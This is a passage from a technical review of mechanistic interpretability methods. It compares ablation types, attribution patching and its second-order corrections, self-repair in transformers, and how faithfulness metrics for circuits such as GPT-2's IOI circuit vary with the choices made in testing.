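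For the median head or MLP block in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation. If this account is right, most of the loss that the older methods measured on this task came from spoofing. Optimal ablation's ranking of components had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from swapping in different names, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation.

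They also repeated causal tracing, replacing the subject's embeddings with an optimized constant instead of adding noise to them. At the last token, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 of GPT-2 XL recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the highest value with noise was 20.2%. Layers that had shown modest effects with noise fell to nearly zero. The optimized constant thus concentrated the effect in fewer layers, which does not by itself make the result more accurate.

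The claim that optimal ablation is canonical depends on accepting Li and Janson's question. Optimal ablation would almost certainly give both Yavuz's capital-city neurons and massive activations a score near zero, because a fixed value serves almost as well as the real activations. That score is right for finding where a model processes information about the input, but it would mislead someone looking for the parts the model cannot run without. The constant is also fitted to the task's own inputs, so it can supply whatever they have in common. Wang and colleagues avoided averaging over IOI sentences for this reason.

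No constant solves the problem of redundancy. In the invented model, optimal ablation gives all three components a score of zero when each is ablated alone. A constant of 2 replaces A exactly, and either B or C can be fixed at 0 because the other is sufficient.

### Self-repair

Redundancy is harder to detect when other components change what they do after an ablation, as the backup heads in the IOI circuit do. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name-mover heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%. They then identified eight backup heads that had taken over the name movers' role. Four of these already behaved much like name movers in the intact model, while the others attended to the two names in different ways.

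Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. They resampled one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its support for the answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally suppress the model's top prediction, also suppressed it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the lost support.

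A single ablation can greatly understate what a component does in the intact model, because later components may compensate for its loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, describe a head that directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. They tested individual heads in several model families on ordinary text and found that this compensation, called self-repair, was usually incomplete and varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes later components overcompensated, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

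Part of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from backup components. Before computing logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains, including the support for the right answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as rough. Zero ablation can distort the scale especially badly. Zero-ablating one head of Pythia-160M could raise the right token's logit even when the head had been supporting that token. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the scale fixed.

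Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is a limited threat to finding circuits, because a few components matter far more than the rest and would stand out even if ablation understated their effects. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be wrongly included or excluded.

The smaller number may sometimes be right. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP block responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3, which is the head's true net contribution. Such cancellation may be common. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even without ablation. They did not find this in GPT-2, so it cannot explain the backup heads in the IOI circuit. Those heads start doing a task they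 were not doing before, so the small effect of ablating the name movers does hide what the name movers do.

A score near zero can therefore arise in two ways. Resampling Yavuz's capital-city neurons did almost nothing because it barely changed their activations, so later components had nothing to compensate for. Ablating the name movers removed the name they were copying, but other heads restored it. An analyst can tell these cases apart by checking how much the activations changed and whether later components changed their outputs in response.

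## Gradient estimates compared with exact patching

Exact patching takes one extra run per attention head for each pair of prompts, which is 1,024 runs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Attribution patching estimates all 1,024 scores from three passes. Where the two disagree, the estimate is wrong, so the important questions are how often this happens and which components it affects.

### Where the error comes from

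Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the exact effect of a patch as a Taylor series. Let a be a component's activation, δ the change that the patch makes to it, and M the output metric, with the rest of the run held fixed:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

The gradient term, ∇M·δ, is the attribution patching estimate. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and δᵀHδ measures how much the slope changes along the direction of the patch. Φ is the remainder. If the curvature changes at a rate of at most L between the original and patched activations, Φ is no larger than L‖δ‖³/6. Halving the patch therefore halves the gradient term but cuts the curvature term to a quarter and the bound on the remainder to an eighth, which is why attribution patching works best for small changes.

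For a numerical case, suppose a component supports the right answer through a later unit that saturates, and also pushes weakly against the answer by writing directly to the output:

M(a) = 4σ(a) − 0.1a

Here σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The activation is 6 on the clean prompt, where M is 3.39, and 0 on the corrupted one, where M is 2.00. Inserting the corrupted value into the clean run lowers M by 1.39. At a = 6, however, the saturating unit's output barely changes with a, and the slope of M is −0.09, nearly all of it from the direct path. The gradient estimate is therefore −0.09 × (−6) = +0.54, which makes the component appear to oppose the answer when it supports it. Without the direct path, the exact effect would be −1.99 and the estimate −0.06, small enough for an analyst to overlook the component.

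### From Nanda's proposal to AtP*

Nanda developed attribution patching and tested it on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Its gradient estimates were close to exact patching for the outputs of attention heads and for most layers, and they recovered the broad outline of the IOI circuit. They were poor for the whole residual stream, where a patch is a large change relative to the stream's size. Relative size matters because the model rescales the stream. The estimates were also poor for the first MLP block. Nanda thinks this block works much like an extension of the word embeddings, whose structure is more discrete than continuous and so poorly suited to a linear approximation.

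Kramár and colleagues then looked for important components that attribution patching ranks too low, and found two common causes. One is saturation in attention. An attention head scores how well its query at one position matches the keys at others, and softmax turns these scores into attention weights that sum to 1. When a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change to a query or key hardly moves the weights, so the gradient is close to zero even if the full patch would shift the head's attention to another token. Their QK fix recalculates the softmax exactly with the patched query or key and uses gradients only from the attention weights onwards. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

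The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component directly raises the metric by 10 and indirectly lowers it by 9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by a tenth, at 9.9, the estimate is 0.1, a tenth of the true value. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time, recompute the estimate, and combine the absolute values:

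score = (1/(L − 1)) × (sum over layers ℓ of |estimate with layer ℓ blocked|)

where L is the number of layers. They call this GradDrop. In the example, with 12 layers, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other ten gives 0.1. The score is 11/11, or 1. The exact match is a coincidence of these numbers, since the aim is only to lift the component away from zero. GradDrop needs up to L extra backward passes. Cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompts, so GradDrop helps less when the analyst averages over many pairs.

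AtP* is attribution patching with both changes. Kramár and colleagues compared it with plain attribution patching and several other shortcuts on Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The other shortcuts patch many components at once, in random subsets or fixed blocks, and use the joint effects to estimate which components matter, which assumes that effects roughly add up. The researchers counted the forward passes each method needed to find and confirm the K components with the largest exact effects. Plain attribution patching needed fewer than all the other shortcuts, and AtP* needed fewer still. This advantage shrank only somewhat when the researchers replaced carefully matched prompts with two unrelated passages of text.

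They also devised a way to put an upper limit on the size of a missed effect. The analyst patches many random subsets of components and, for each component outside the top K, compares the average effect of the subsets that contain it with that of the subsets that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the component's effect at a chosen confidence level. The largest of these limits applies to every component the analyst has not checked.

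Kramár and colleagues tested how well the estimates ranked components, but did not measure how well they matched the size of the exact effects. They ignored false positives because exact patching would expose them. On the IOI task, AtP* did noticeably worse when they measured effects by restoring clean values instead of inserting corrupted ones, and they had no satisfactory explanation for this.

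### Local curvature and the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang argue that the main error in gradient estimates comes from how the network downstream of the patch responds, and that earlier fixes fail because they address only nonlinearity near the component. To test this on MLP neurons, they compared the curvature of the metric with f″(z), the curvature of the neuron's activation function f at its input z. Across three model families, the metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times the activation function's, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the gradient estimates with ½f″(z)δ² produced errors above 750%, worse than leaving the estimates uncorrected.

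This is good evidence against that formula, but it does not establish where the error arises. The formula gives a change in the neuron's output, but it doesn't multiply that change by the slope of the metric with respect to the output, which is needed to get the change in the metric. A correction without this factor can fail badly even if the neuron's own curvature causes most of the error.

Zhang and Wang's other measurements suggest that a neuron's own activation function adds to the error in the gradient estimate. Patching a neuron just before this function has exactly the same effect as patching it just after, because later components receive the same value. Yet the gradient estimate's median error in Pythia-410M was 35.2% before the function and 4.3% after it. In Pythia-2.8B, the errors were 35.4% and 6.2%. Kramár and colleagues had scored neurons after the function for this reason.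 Zhang and Wang's claim is safer for attention heads, whose outputs enter the residual stream through a linear step. Any error in estimating the effect of a head's output must therefore come from later in the model.

On Pythia-410M, the paper's own reimplementation of AtP* reduced the median error for heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, and its second-order correction reduced the error to 1.0%. This comparison is limited because it patches the outputs of heads, whereas the QK fix in AtP* addresses queries and keys, which come before the softmax.

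### Correcting the estimate with second derivatives

The correction adds the curvature term to the estimate:

corrected estimate = ∇M·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The method requires only the product of H and δ, and calculating all of H would take far too much compute. One backward pass gives the gradient g, and a second, through the scalar g·δ, gives Hδ. Zhang and Wang call the method HVP because Hδ is a Hessian-vector product. On Pythia-410M, HVP took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 for attribution patching.

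They also define a reliability score, which divides the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M·δ|)

Curvature hardly matters when the score is far below 1, but when the score is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. For large patches, the path is split into K equal steps, and the gradient and curvature are recomputed at each step. The bound on the remainder then falls in proportion to 1/K².

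Applied to the saturating example, these formulas give:

| | Inserting the corrupted value (6 to 0) | Restoring the clean value (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact effect | −1.39 | +1.39 |
| Gradient estimate | +0.54 | +5.40 |
| Curvature term | −0.18 | 0 |
| Corrected in one step | +0.36 | +5.40 |
| Corrected in three steps | −1.20 | +1.61 |
| Reliability score | 0.33 | 0 |

From the clean side, the one-step correction leaves the sign wrong because the curvature is also small in a flat region. From the corrupted side, σ is at its midpoint, where its curvature is zero. The reliability score is therefore 0, although the estimate is almost four times too large. The score leaves out the remainder, which contains all the error. Three steps bring both estimates close to the exact effect.

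Zhang and Wang describe a batched calculation that finds every component's share of the correction in only two backward passes, but each share includes interactions with the other components. If δ contains the changes to every component, component i's share is the sum over j of δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ. The correction for patching component i alone is δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ, and isolating that term generally takes a separate pass for each component.

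### How much the correction recovers

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on five model families (GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1), with models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, factual completion and the task of completing a range of years with a later year, known as Greater-Than. For IOI they swapped names, and for the other two they replaced one token with a random one. The metric was the log-probability of the right answer. Their main measure is the average error on the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. These are six of the 14 combinations of model and task:

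| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
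| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |

The one-step correction reduced the error in every combination except IOI on Pythia-410M, where it more than doubled it. Zhang and Wang attribute this increase to patches too large for the Taylor approximation. Using five steps reversed much of the increase and cut the error for IOI on Llama-3.1-8B by 82%. The error fell least on the factual prompts, where it was still between 32% and 64% after five steps, depending on the model.

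Integrated gradients is the natural alternative to the correction. In this comparison, it moves one head at a time along its own path, which takes 10 backward passes per head. With an equal number of passes, the five-step correction did better than integrated gradients on two of nine tasks and tied on the other seven. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would need about 25 GPU-days per task for Llama-3.1-8B. The one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours on the larger models.

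Curvature may not explain all of the remaining error. With more steps, integrated gradients along a single head's path should converge on the exact effect of patching that head. But for IOI on Pythia-410M, the error rose from 17.3% with 10 steps to 18.5% with 35. Either the effect changes very abruptly somewhere along the path, or the calculation does not quite match the exact patch it is compared with.

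The size of the improvement also depends on which heads are included. Over all heads, most of which matter little, the one-step correction reduced the median error by 72% to 90%, but on the five most important heads for IOI in GPT-2, it reduced the error by a third. The choice of heads can also change which methods appear to help. GIM, a method that alters how gradients pass through the softmax, reduced the median error over all heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.6%, but gave significantly larger errors than plain attribution patching on the top five heads in 12 of 13 tasks.

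When finding circuits, an error in a head's estimated effect matters mainly if it moves the head across the cut-off. Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small, part of the published IOI circuit, ranks 7th by exact patching with an effect of 0.765. Attribution patching gives it 0.174 and ranks it 27th. The correction raises it to 0.404 and 12th place, and its reliability score of 1.32 marks the original estimate as suspect. Attribution patching finds 19 of the top 20 heads by exact patching, and the corrected version finds all 20. The corrected version also finds one more head at cut-offs of 10, 15 and 26.

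Agreement is much lower on Greater-Than. In GPT-2, attribution patching found 70.1% of the top five heads, the one-step correction 72.5% and the five-step correction 83.2%. For the top 20, the figures were 49.1%, 49.1% and 53.8%. Two lists of 20 that share 53.8% of their heads have a Jaccard index of about 0.37, so even the best estimate gives a substantially different set of heads from exact patching.

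Zhang and Wang suggest computing the reliability score for every component and correcting only those above a threshold. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but 64% of the flagged components were false alarms. On GPT-2, a threshold of 0.1 kept 97% of the benefit of correcting every component, reportedly with 28% of the computation. That saving is doubtful for the one-step correction, because computing the score already involves computing the correction. The score is more useful for choosing components for a multi-step correction or an exact patch.

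### Edges, joint paths and relevance

A high score for a head doesn't show which later components use its output. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of each connection:

score of the edge from u to v = (change in what u writes to the residual stream) · (gradient of the metric with respect to v's input)

Kramár and colleagues point out that the first factor depends only on u and the second only on v. The usual three passes are therefore enough to compute both factors, which are then multiplied. EAP makes it practical to score tens of thousands of edges, as automated circuit searches require, but it still has the errors of the linear approximation.

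EAP-IG combines EAP with integrated gradients to reduce the effect of saturation. In the version that Zhang and Wang describe, it moves all the activations together from their clean to their corrupted values in a fixed number of steps and averages the gradients along the way. The amount of computation depends on the number of steps, not the number of components. An edge whose gradient is zero at one end of the path can still receive a score from gradients elsewhere on the path. But the scores include interactions between components that move at the same time, as they did for B and C in the invented model. EAP-IG and exact patching of a single edge therefore differ partly because they measure different things, and adding steps will not eliminate the gap between them.

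Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the form of the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older technique works backwards through the model, dividing the output score among the components of each layer. Its rules for nonlinear steps are meant to avoid the noisy or vanishing gradients that occur there. Zhang and Wang cite RelP as an improvement for finding circuits but left it out of their main comparison because it scores parts of the model at a different level of detail.

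### Gradients as a screen

Nanda presented attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, and suggested checking the highest-scoring components with exact patches. Kramár and colleagues built their evaluation around the same procedure. These exact checks make many of the errors described here harmless. An inflated score leads to one unnecessary run, and an inaccurate score doesn't matter if the component still ranks high enough to be checked. An analyst who patched the top 30 heads, for example, would have found the true effect of head 4.11 without any second-order correction.

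Checking a gradient estimate against exact patching shows only how closely the two agree, and exact patching can itself miss components. Exact patching with the name swap missed two of the IOI circuit's three name movers, so a perfect estimate of it would miss them too. Zhang and Wang's Greater-Than results raise a similar problem. They report replacing the token at position 3, which comes before the first year, in sentences that begin "The war lasted from the year". If they ran the experiment this way, their reference ranking shows which heads respond to a changed word near the start of the sentence, and these may not be the heads that compare years. Their recovery figures measure agreement with that ranking, not with the published circuits.

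Gradient estimates are sometimes better than exact patching for finding relevant components. When later heads compensate for a patched name mover, the exact effect is small, but the gradient's linear estimate can still be large because it does not capture the compensation. Nanda considers this an advantage of the approximation, since it reveals a head that redundancy would otherwise hide. That advantage is lost if an analyst then discards the head because its exact effect is small.

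False negatives are more serious, because nobody patches a component that the screen has ranked near the bottom. AtP* reduces their number, and patching random subsets of components can put an upper bound on the effects of those that remain, provided that effects roughly add up. The effects of redundant components don't add up. In the invented model, the output falls by 2 when B and C are both corrupted, but doesn't fall when only one of them is. Kramár and colleagues put each component in a random subset with a probability of 1% or 3%. At 3%, only 3% of the subsets containing B also contain C, so B's average effect is about 0.06. The test could correctly show that B has almost no effect on its own, and exact patching of B would confirm it, but the list would still omit B and C, which together carry the whole behaviour.

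## One published circuit scored by many faithfulness tests

Researchers use faithfulness tests to check whether a group of components can carry out a behaviour together, which scoring components one at a time does not show. They ablate everything outside the group and compare the output with the full model's. The closer the match, the more faithful the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept published circuits fixed and changed only the test. The IOI circuit could score above 100% or below 0%, depending on the test.

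### The IOI circuit and its original score

The circuit that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads in seven groups, with each head acting at particular token positions. These head-position pairs are 1.1% of all such pairs in the model. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before. The induction heads rely on previous-token heads to do this. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name movers towards "Mary". The other two groups are the negative name movers, which make that answer less likely, and the backup name movers.

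To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it, taking the means from their sentences with three unrelated names. The average logit difference then differed from the full model's 3.56 by 0.46, or 13%, so they credited the circuit with 87% of the model's performance. They left all the MLP blocks running. The model cannot do the task when every MLP block after the first layer is knocked out, so the 26 heads do not perform it on their own.

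A high score is also weak evidence that a circuit is complete. A simpler version of the circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, still came within 0.1 of the full model. Wang and colleagues then removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. The two still matched when they removed random groups of heads or whole classes, but a greedy search found groups whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09.

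### Six choices that define a test

Miller and colleagues list six decisions behind any faithfulness score:

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLP blocks, neurons, or learned features | Heads |
| Component to ablate | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, a mean, or the value from another prompt | Mean |
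| Token positions | All positions, or those that the circuit specifies | Specified positions |
| Direction | Remove clean values from a clean run, or restore them in a corrupted run | Remove |
| Set to change | The circuit, or its complement (everything else) | Complement |

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

The expected result for a good circuit depends on the direction of the test and the set of components it changes. Corrupting the circuit in a clean run should destroy the behaviour, while corrupting the complement should leave it intact. In a corrupted run, restoring the circuit should bring the behaviour back, but restoring the complement should not.

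Restoring a circuit in a corrupted run and corrupting everything outside it in a clean run both measure how closely the circuit reproduces the full model. The second test is stricter when it corrupts every edge outside the circuit, because clean information can then reach the output only through the circuit's own edges. When an experimenter restores the circuit's heads in a corrupted run, their clean outputs reach every later component, including through connections that the circuit leaves out.

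For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues measured the effects of three of the six choices: component, replacement value and token positions. They argue that the other three also matter but did not vary them in this re-test. They released their software as a library, AutoCircuit, which a later study used to score circuits under thousands of settings.

### What each change did to the score

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the scores were substantially higher. This is surprising because ablating edges should be the harsher test, since it also cuts connections between the circuit's own heads that the published diagram omits. Those extra connections, taken together, probably work against the right answer.

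Replacing activations with values from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with means. The difference was statistically significant for nodes (p = 0.00001) but not for edges. Scores also fell consistently when Miller and colleagues ablated at every token position instead of following the positions in the circuit.

The test that best matches the published description ablates edges at specific positions, and it gave a median score well over 100%. A score above 100% means the model prefers the right name more strongly with the connections outside the circuit ablated than with them intact. The circuit must therefore omit something that weakens this preference, even though it already includes the negative name movers.

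Smaller details of the test also affected the score. It rose steadily with the number of three-name sentences used to calculate the means, and Wang and colleagues had used only about seven per template. The circuit also scored higher on sentences that begin with the repeated name ("John and Mary ... John") than on those that begin with the answer ("Mary and John ... John"). Even with the test fixed, the middle half of the scores for individual sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

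Two other circuits gave similar results. The circuit for completing Python documentation did much better under edge ablation with means than with values from another prompt. In Pythia-2.8B, a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays also had much higher accuracy with means. Part of that gap arises because the two ablations have different baselines. Replacing every activation with its mean reduces accuracy to chance, about 33%, whereas replacing every activation with its value from another prompt reduces it to 0%, because the other prompt always names a player of a different sport. Miller and colleagues add that the original study was meant to find where recall happens rather than to isolate a complete circuit, so the low score does not refute it.

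### Two ways to average

The score also depends on when the analyst calculates the percentage. Suppose there are only two prompts, with these logit differences:

| | Full model | Circuit | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Mean | 2.25 | 2 | 89% or 137.5% |

Dividing the mean circuit value by the mean full-model value (the ratio of means) gives 2/2.25, or 89%, which makes the circuit look slightly weaker than the model. Averaging the percentages for each prompt (the mean of ratios) gives (75% + 200%)/2, or 137.5%, which makes it look much stronger. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of means. On the same IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues found that the mean of ratios was substantially higher.

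The ratio of means gives most weight to prompts on which the full model strongly prefers one name. The mean of ratios weights all prompts equally, but it becomes unstable when the full model barely distinguishes the names. If the difference is 0.01 for the full model and 1 for the circuit, the circuit recovers 10,000%. Small denominators like this could easily produce the extreme outliers on the IOI task, and those outliers would reveal little about the circuit.

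Neither average shows whether the circuit matches the model on individual prompts, because scores of 0% and 200% also average to 100%. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend examining the worst cases as well as the average. Researchers still have not settled on one formula. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a ratio of means, while *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) averages the fraction recovered on each prompt.

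### A compiled transformer with a known circuit

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained language model, so a poor score could reflect a fault in either the circuit or the test. To tell the two apart, Miller and colleagues used Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One such model, X-Proportion, computes at each position what fraction of the characters so far are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

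The model has two layers with one attention head each, but it does not use the first head or the second MLP block. The remaining parts are the input, the first MLP block, the second head and the output. The second head uses a direct edge from the input only to get the position of each token. It needs the positions to count characters up to the current one and exclude later ones. The positions are the same for every input string.

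The edge belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which erases the positions and so stops the head from working, but not under resampling from another string, which leaves the positions unchanged.

An earlier study used this model to test three automatic search algorithms and counted the edge as part of the true circuit, as zero ablation requires. The algorithms relied on resampling or an approximation of it, and appeared to fail. Miller and colleagues modified two of the algorithms to score edges instead of nodes, so that the algorithms and the test used the same type of component and the same replacement value. When they also took the circuit that resampling requires as the true one, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

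The same thing happens with component A in the invented model. If corrupted values replace A and C, the circuit {B} keeps the output at 4, which is 100% of the clean value. If zeros replace them, the output drops to 2, or 50%, and only adding A to the circuit restores it to 4.

### An unreliable score or a different task

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. An IOI circuit tested with zero ablation has to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. Mean ablation supplies that information through the averages, so the circuit only needs the components that select the right name. Different scores can therefore be correct answers to different questions, and a set of prompts has no best circuit until the analyst specifies an ablation. The compiled model is strong evidence for this view, because its program is known and each version of the circuit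 is right for its own test.

This argument does not explain all the variation. Someone who wants to know whether a circuit chooses the right name has no reason to prefer means taken over seven sentences to means taken over a hundred. The size of the reference set is a matter of measurement quality, so a score that depends on it is unreliable. The order of averaging is partly a choice about how to weight examples, but an average that a few tiny denominators can dominate is a poor summary.

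Other choices have a right answer. Miller and colleagues say that analysts should test a circuit specified as edges by ablating edges, and should follow its token positions if it specifies them. The IOI circuit scores well over 100% on that test, which is evidence against the circuit as published. The variation in scores between prompts is also evidence against it, except for the outliers caused by small denominators.

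Newer circuits are also sensitive to the replacement value. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) evaluates a circuit by replacing the values on all edges outside it with values from the corrupted prompt. When mean values were used instead, its documentation circuits for Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one for Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. *Circuit Condensation* suggests that sensitivity grows with the share of edges ablated, because the unmodified models' circuits that still scored well with a different replacement generally kept most of the edges. If so, smaller circuits, which are easier to understand, depend more on the test used to find them.

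*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation on the grounds that it produces much more complete circuits than activation patching. The paper acknowledges that a stricter test would replace each supposedly irrelevant node with any value the node takes on the training data. In early experiments, that test was much harder to pass.

### A common test for circuit-finding methods

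One response to this variety is to agree on a single test. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) fixes the tasks, the metric and the corrupted prompt for every input. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions, using four language models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. A private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the benchmark.

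MIB defines the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. Subtracting m(∅) removes what the ablated model achieves without any circuit. If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the fully ablated model 1, the circuit recovers 2/3 of the behaviour instead of 3/4.

The benchmark compares methods across a range of circuit sizes, so that the result does not depend on one cut-off. Each method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. Let C_k be the circuit containing a fraction k of the edges. Two areas summarize the resulting curve:

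CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, measures how well a circuit does the task, so higher is better. CMD, the circuit-model distance, measures any departure from the full model, so 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues separated the two because earlier studies had used "faithfulness" for both. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers could score above 1, which would raise its CPR but worsen its CMD.

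The table gives some of the results for IOI. The last column is for a fifth model, which Mueller and colleagues trained to implement a known IOI circuit. It shows how well each method ranks that circuit's edges above other edges, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance.

| Method for finding circuits | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Ranking of known edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
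| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP, corrupted-prompt values | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP, means | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| EAP, optimal constants | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| EAP-IG along the input path, corrupted-prompt values | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

EAP-IG with corrupted-prompt values had the best average scores on both CPR and CMD across tasks and models. Patching each edge exactly did not always score best, and it produced poor circuits for Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples, or that the effects of removing edges one at a time do not predict the effect of removing many together. Circuits made of nodes scored badly partly because the benchmark counts including a node as including all its outgoing edges, so these circuits cannot be as small as those made of edges.

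Corrupted-prompt values beat means and optimal constants. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because all the final evaluations also used corrupted-prompt values. The order reversed on the model with the known circuit, where means and optimal constants did slightly better. On that model, EAP-IG along the input path also did worse than all three versions of EAP. These differences are small and come from one model and one task, but this is the only comparison in the table that does not score circuits by ablation.

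The ranking also depends on the corrupted prompts. For IOI, MIB replaces only the second mention of the repeated name, using a third name. This removes the repetition but, unlike Wang and colleagues' three-name sentences, leaves both candidate answers in the sentence. Zhang and Nanda showed that corrupting different words can reveal different heads, so a method that succeeds on one version may fail on the other. Mueller and colleagues say that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task.

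Another drawback of averaging over sizes is that it gives very small circuits little weight. Circuits with fewer than 1% of the edges cover only 1% of the range of k, so a method could recover nothing at those sizes and still have a CMD below 0.02. A low CMD is therefore little evidence that a method finds the very small circuits that researchers usually hope to explain.

A fixed test does let researchers measure progress on that test. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report a competition built on MIB, where three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. The teams made notable gains by combining methods and by regularization. One entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), used an optimizer to choose the connected set of edges with the highest total score. The optimizer found much higher totals than a greedy search did,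 but faithfulness improved only modestly, so the edge scores seem to be an imperfect guide to which edges matter.

### Checking the metric against behaviour

Even after researchers settle on a test, its metric may not capture the behaviour of interest. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, checked their metric before looking for a circuit. They studied anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts a later estimate towards itself. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options. Before each question, they put a sentence about a slot machine containing a low number, a high number or, as a control, a string of Xs.

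Their metric was the logit of the right option minus the logit of the option that matched the irrelevant number. In all four Qwen and Llama models, the irrelevant number lowered this difference on average, as anchoring would predict. They compared the drop with the shift in the model's average estimate across all nine options. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.18 to 0.75, depending on the model and whether the number was low or high.

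To score a circuit, Owusu and colleagues ran the control prompt, kept the circuit's activations, and replaced all the others with values from the anchored prompt. EAP-IG had CPR scores of 0.92 to 0.97, and attribution patching of nodes had scores of 0.36 to 0.67. Owusu and colleagues limited faithfulness to between 0 and 1 before calculating the area, so a circuit that overshot the full model counted as a perfect match. This prevents extreme values from dominating, but it also hides the kind of overshooting that Miller and colleagues found in the IOI circuit.

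The behavioural check shows how far each score can be trusted. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with high numbers, EAP-IG scored 0.95, but the correlation between the metric and the shift in estimates was only 0.18. The circuit accounts for nearly all of the change in the logit difference, but that change poorly predicts how far the number moves the model's estimate on a given question. For the base version of the same model, the score was 0.97 and the correlation was 0.75, which is much stronger evidence that the circuit is relevant to anchoring.

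## Different algorithms, different circuits for the same task

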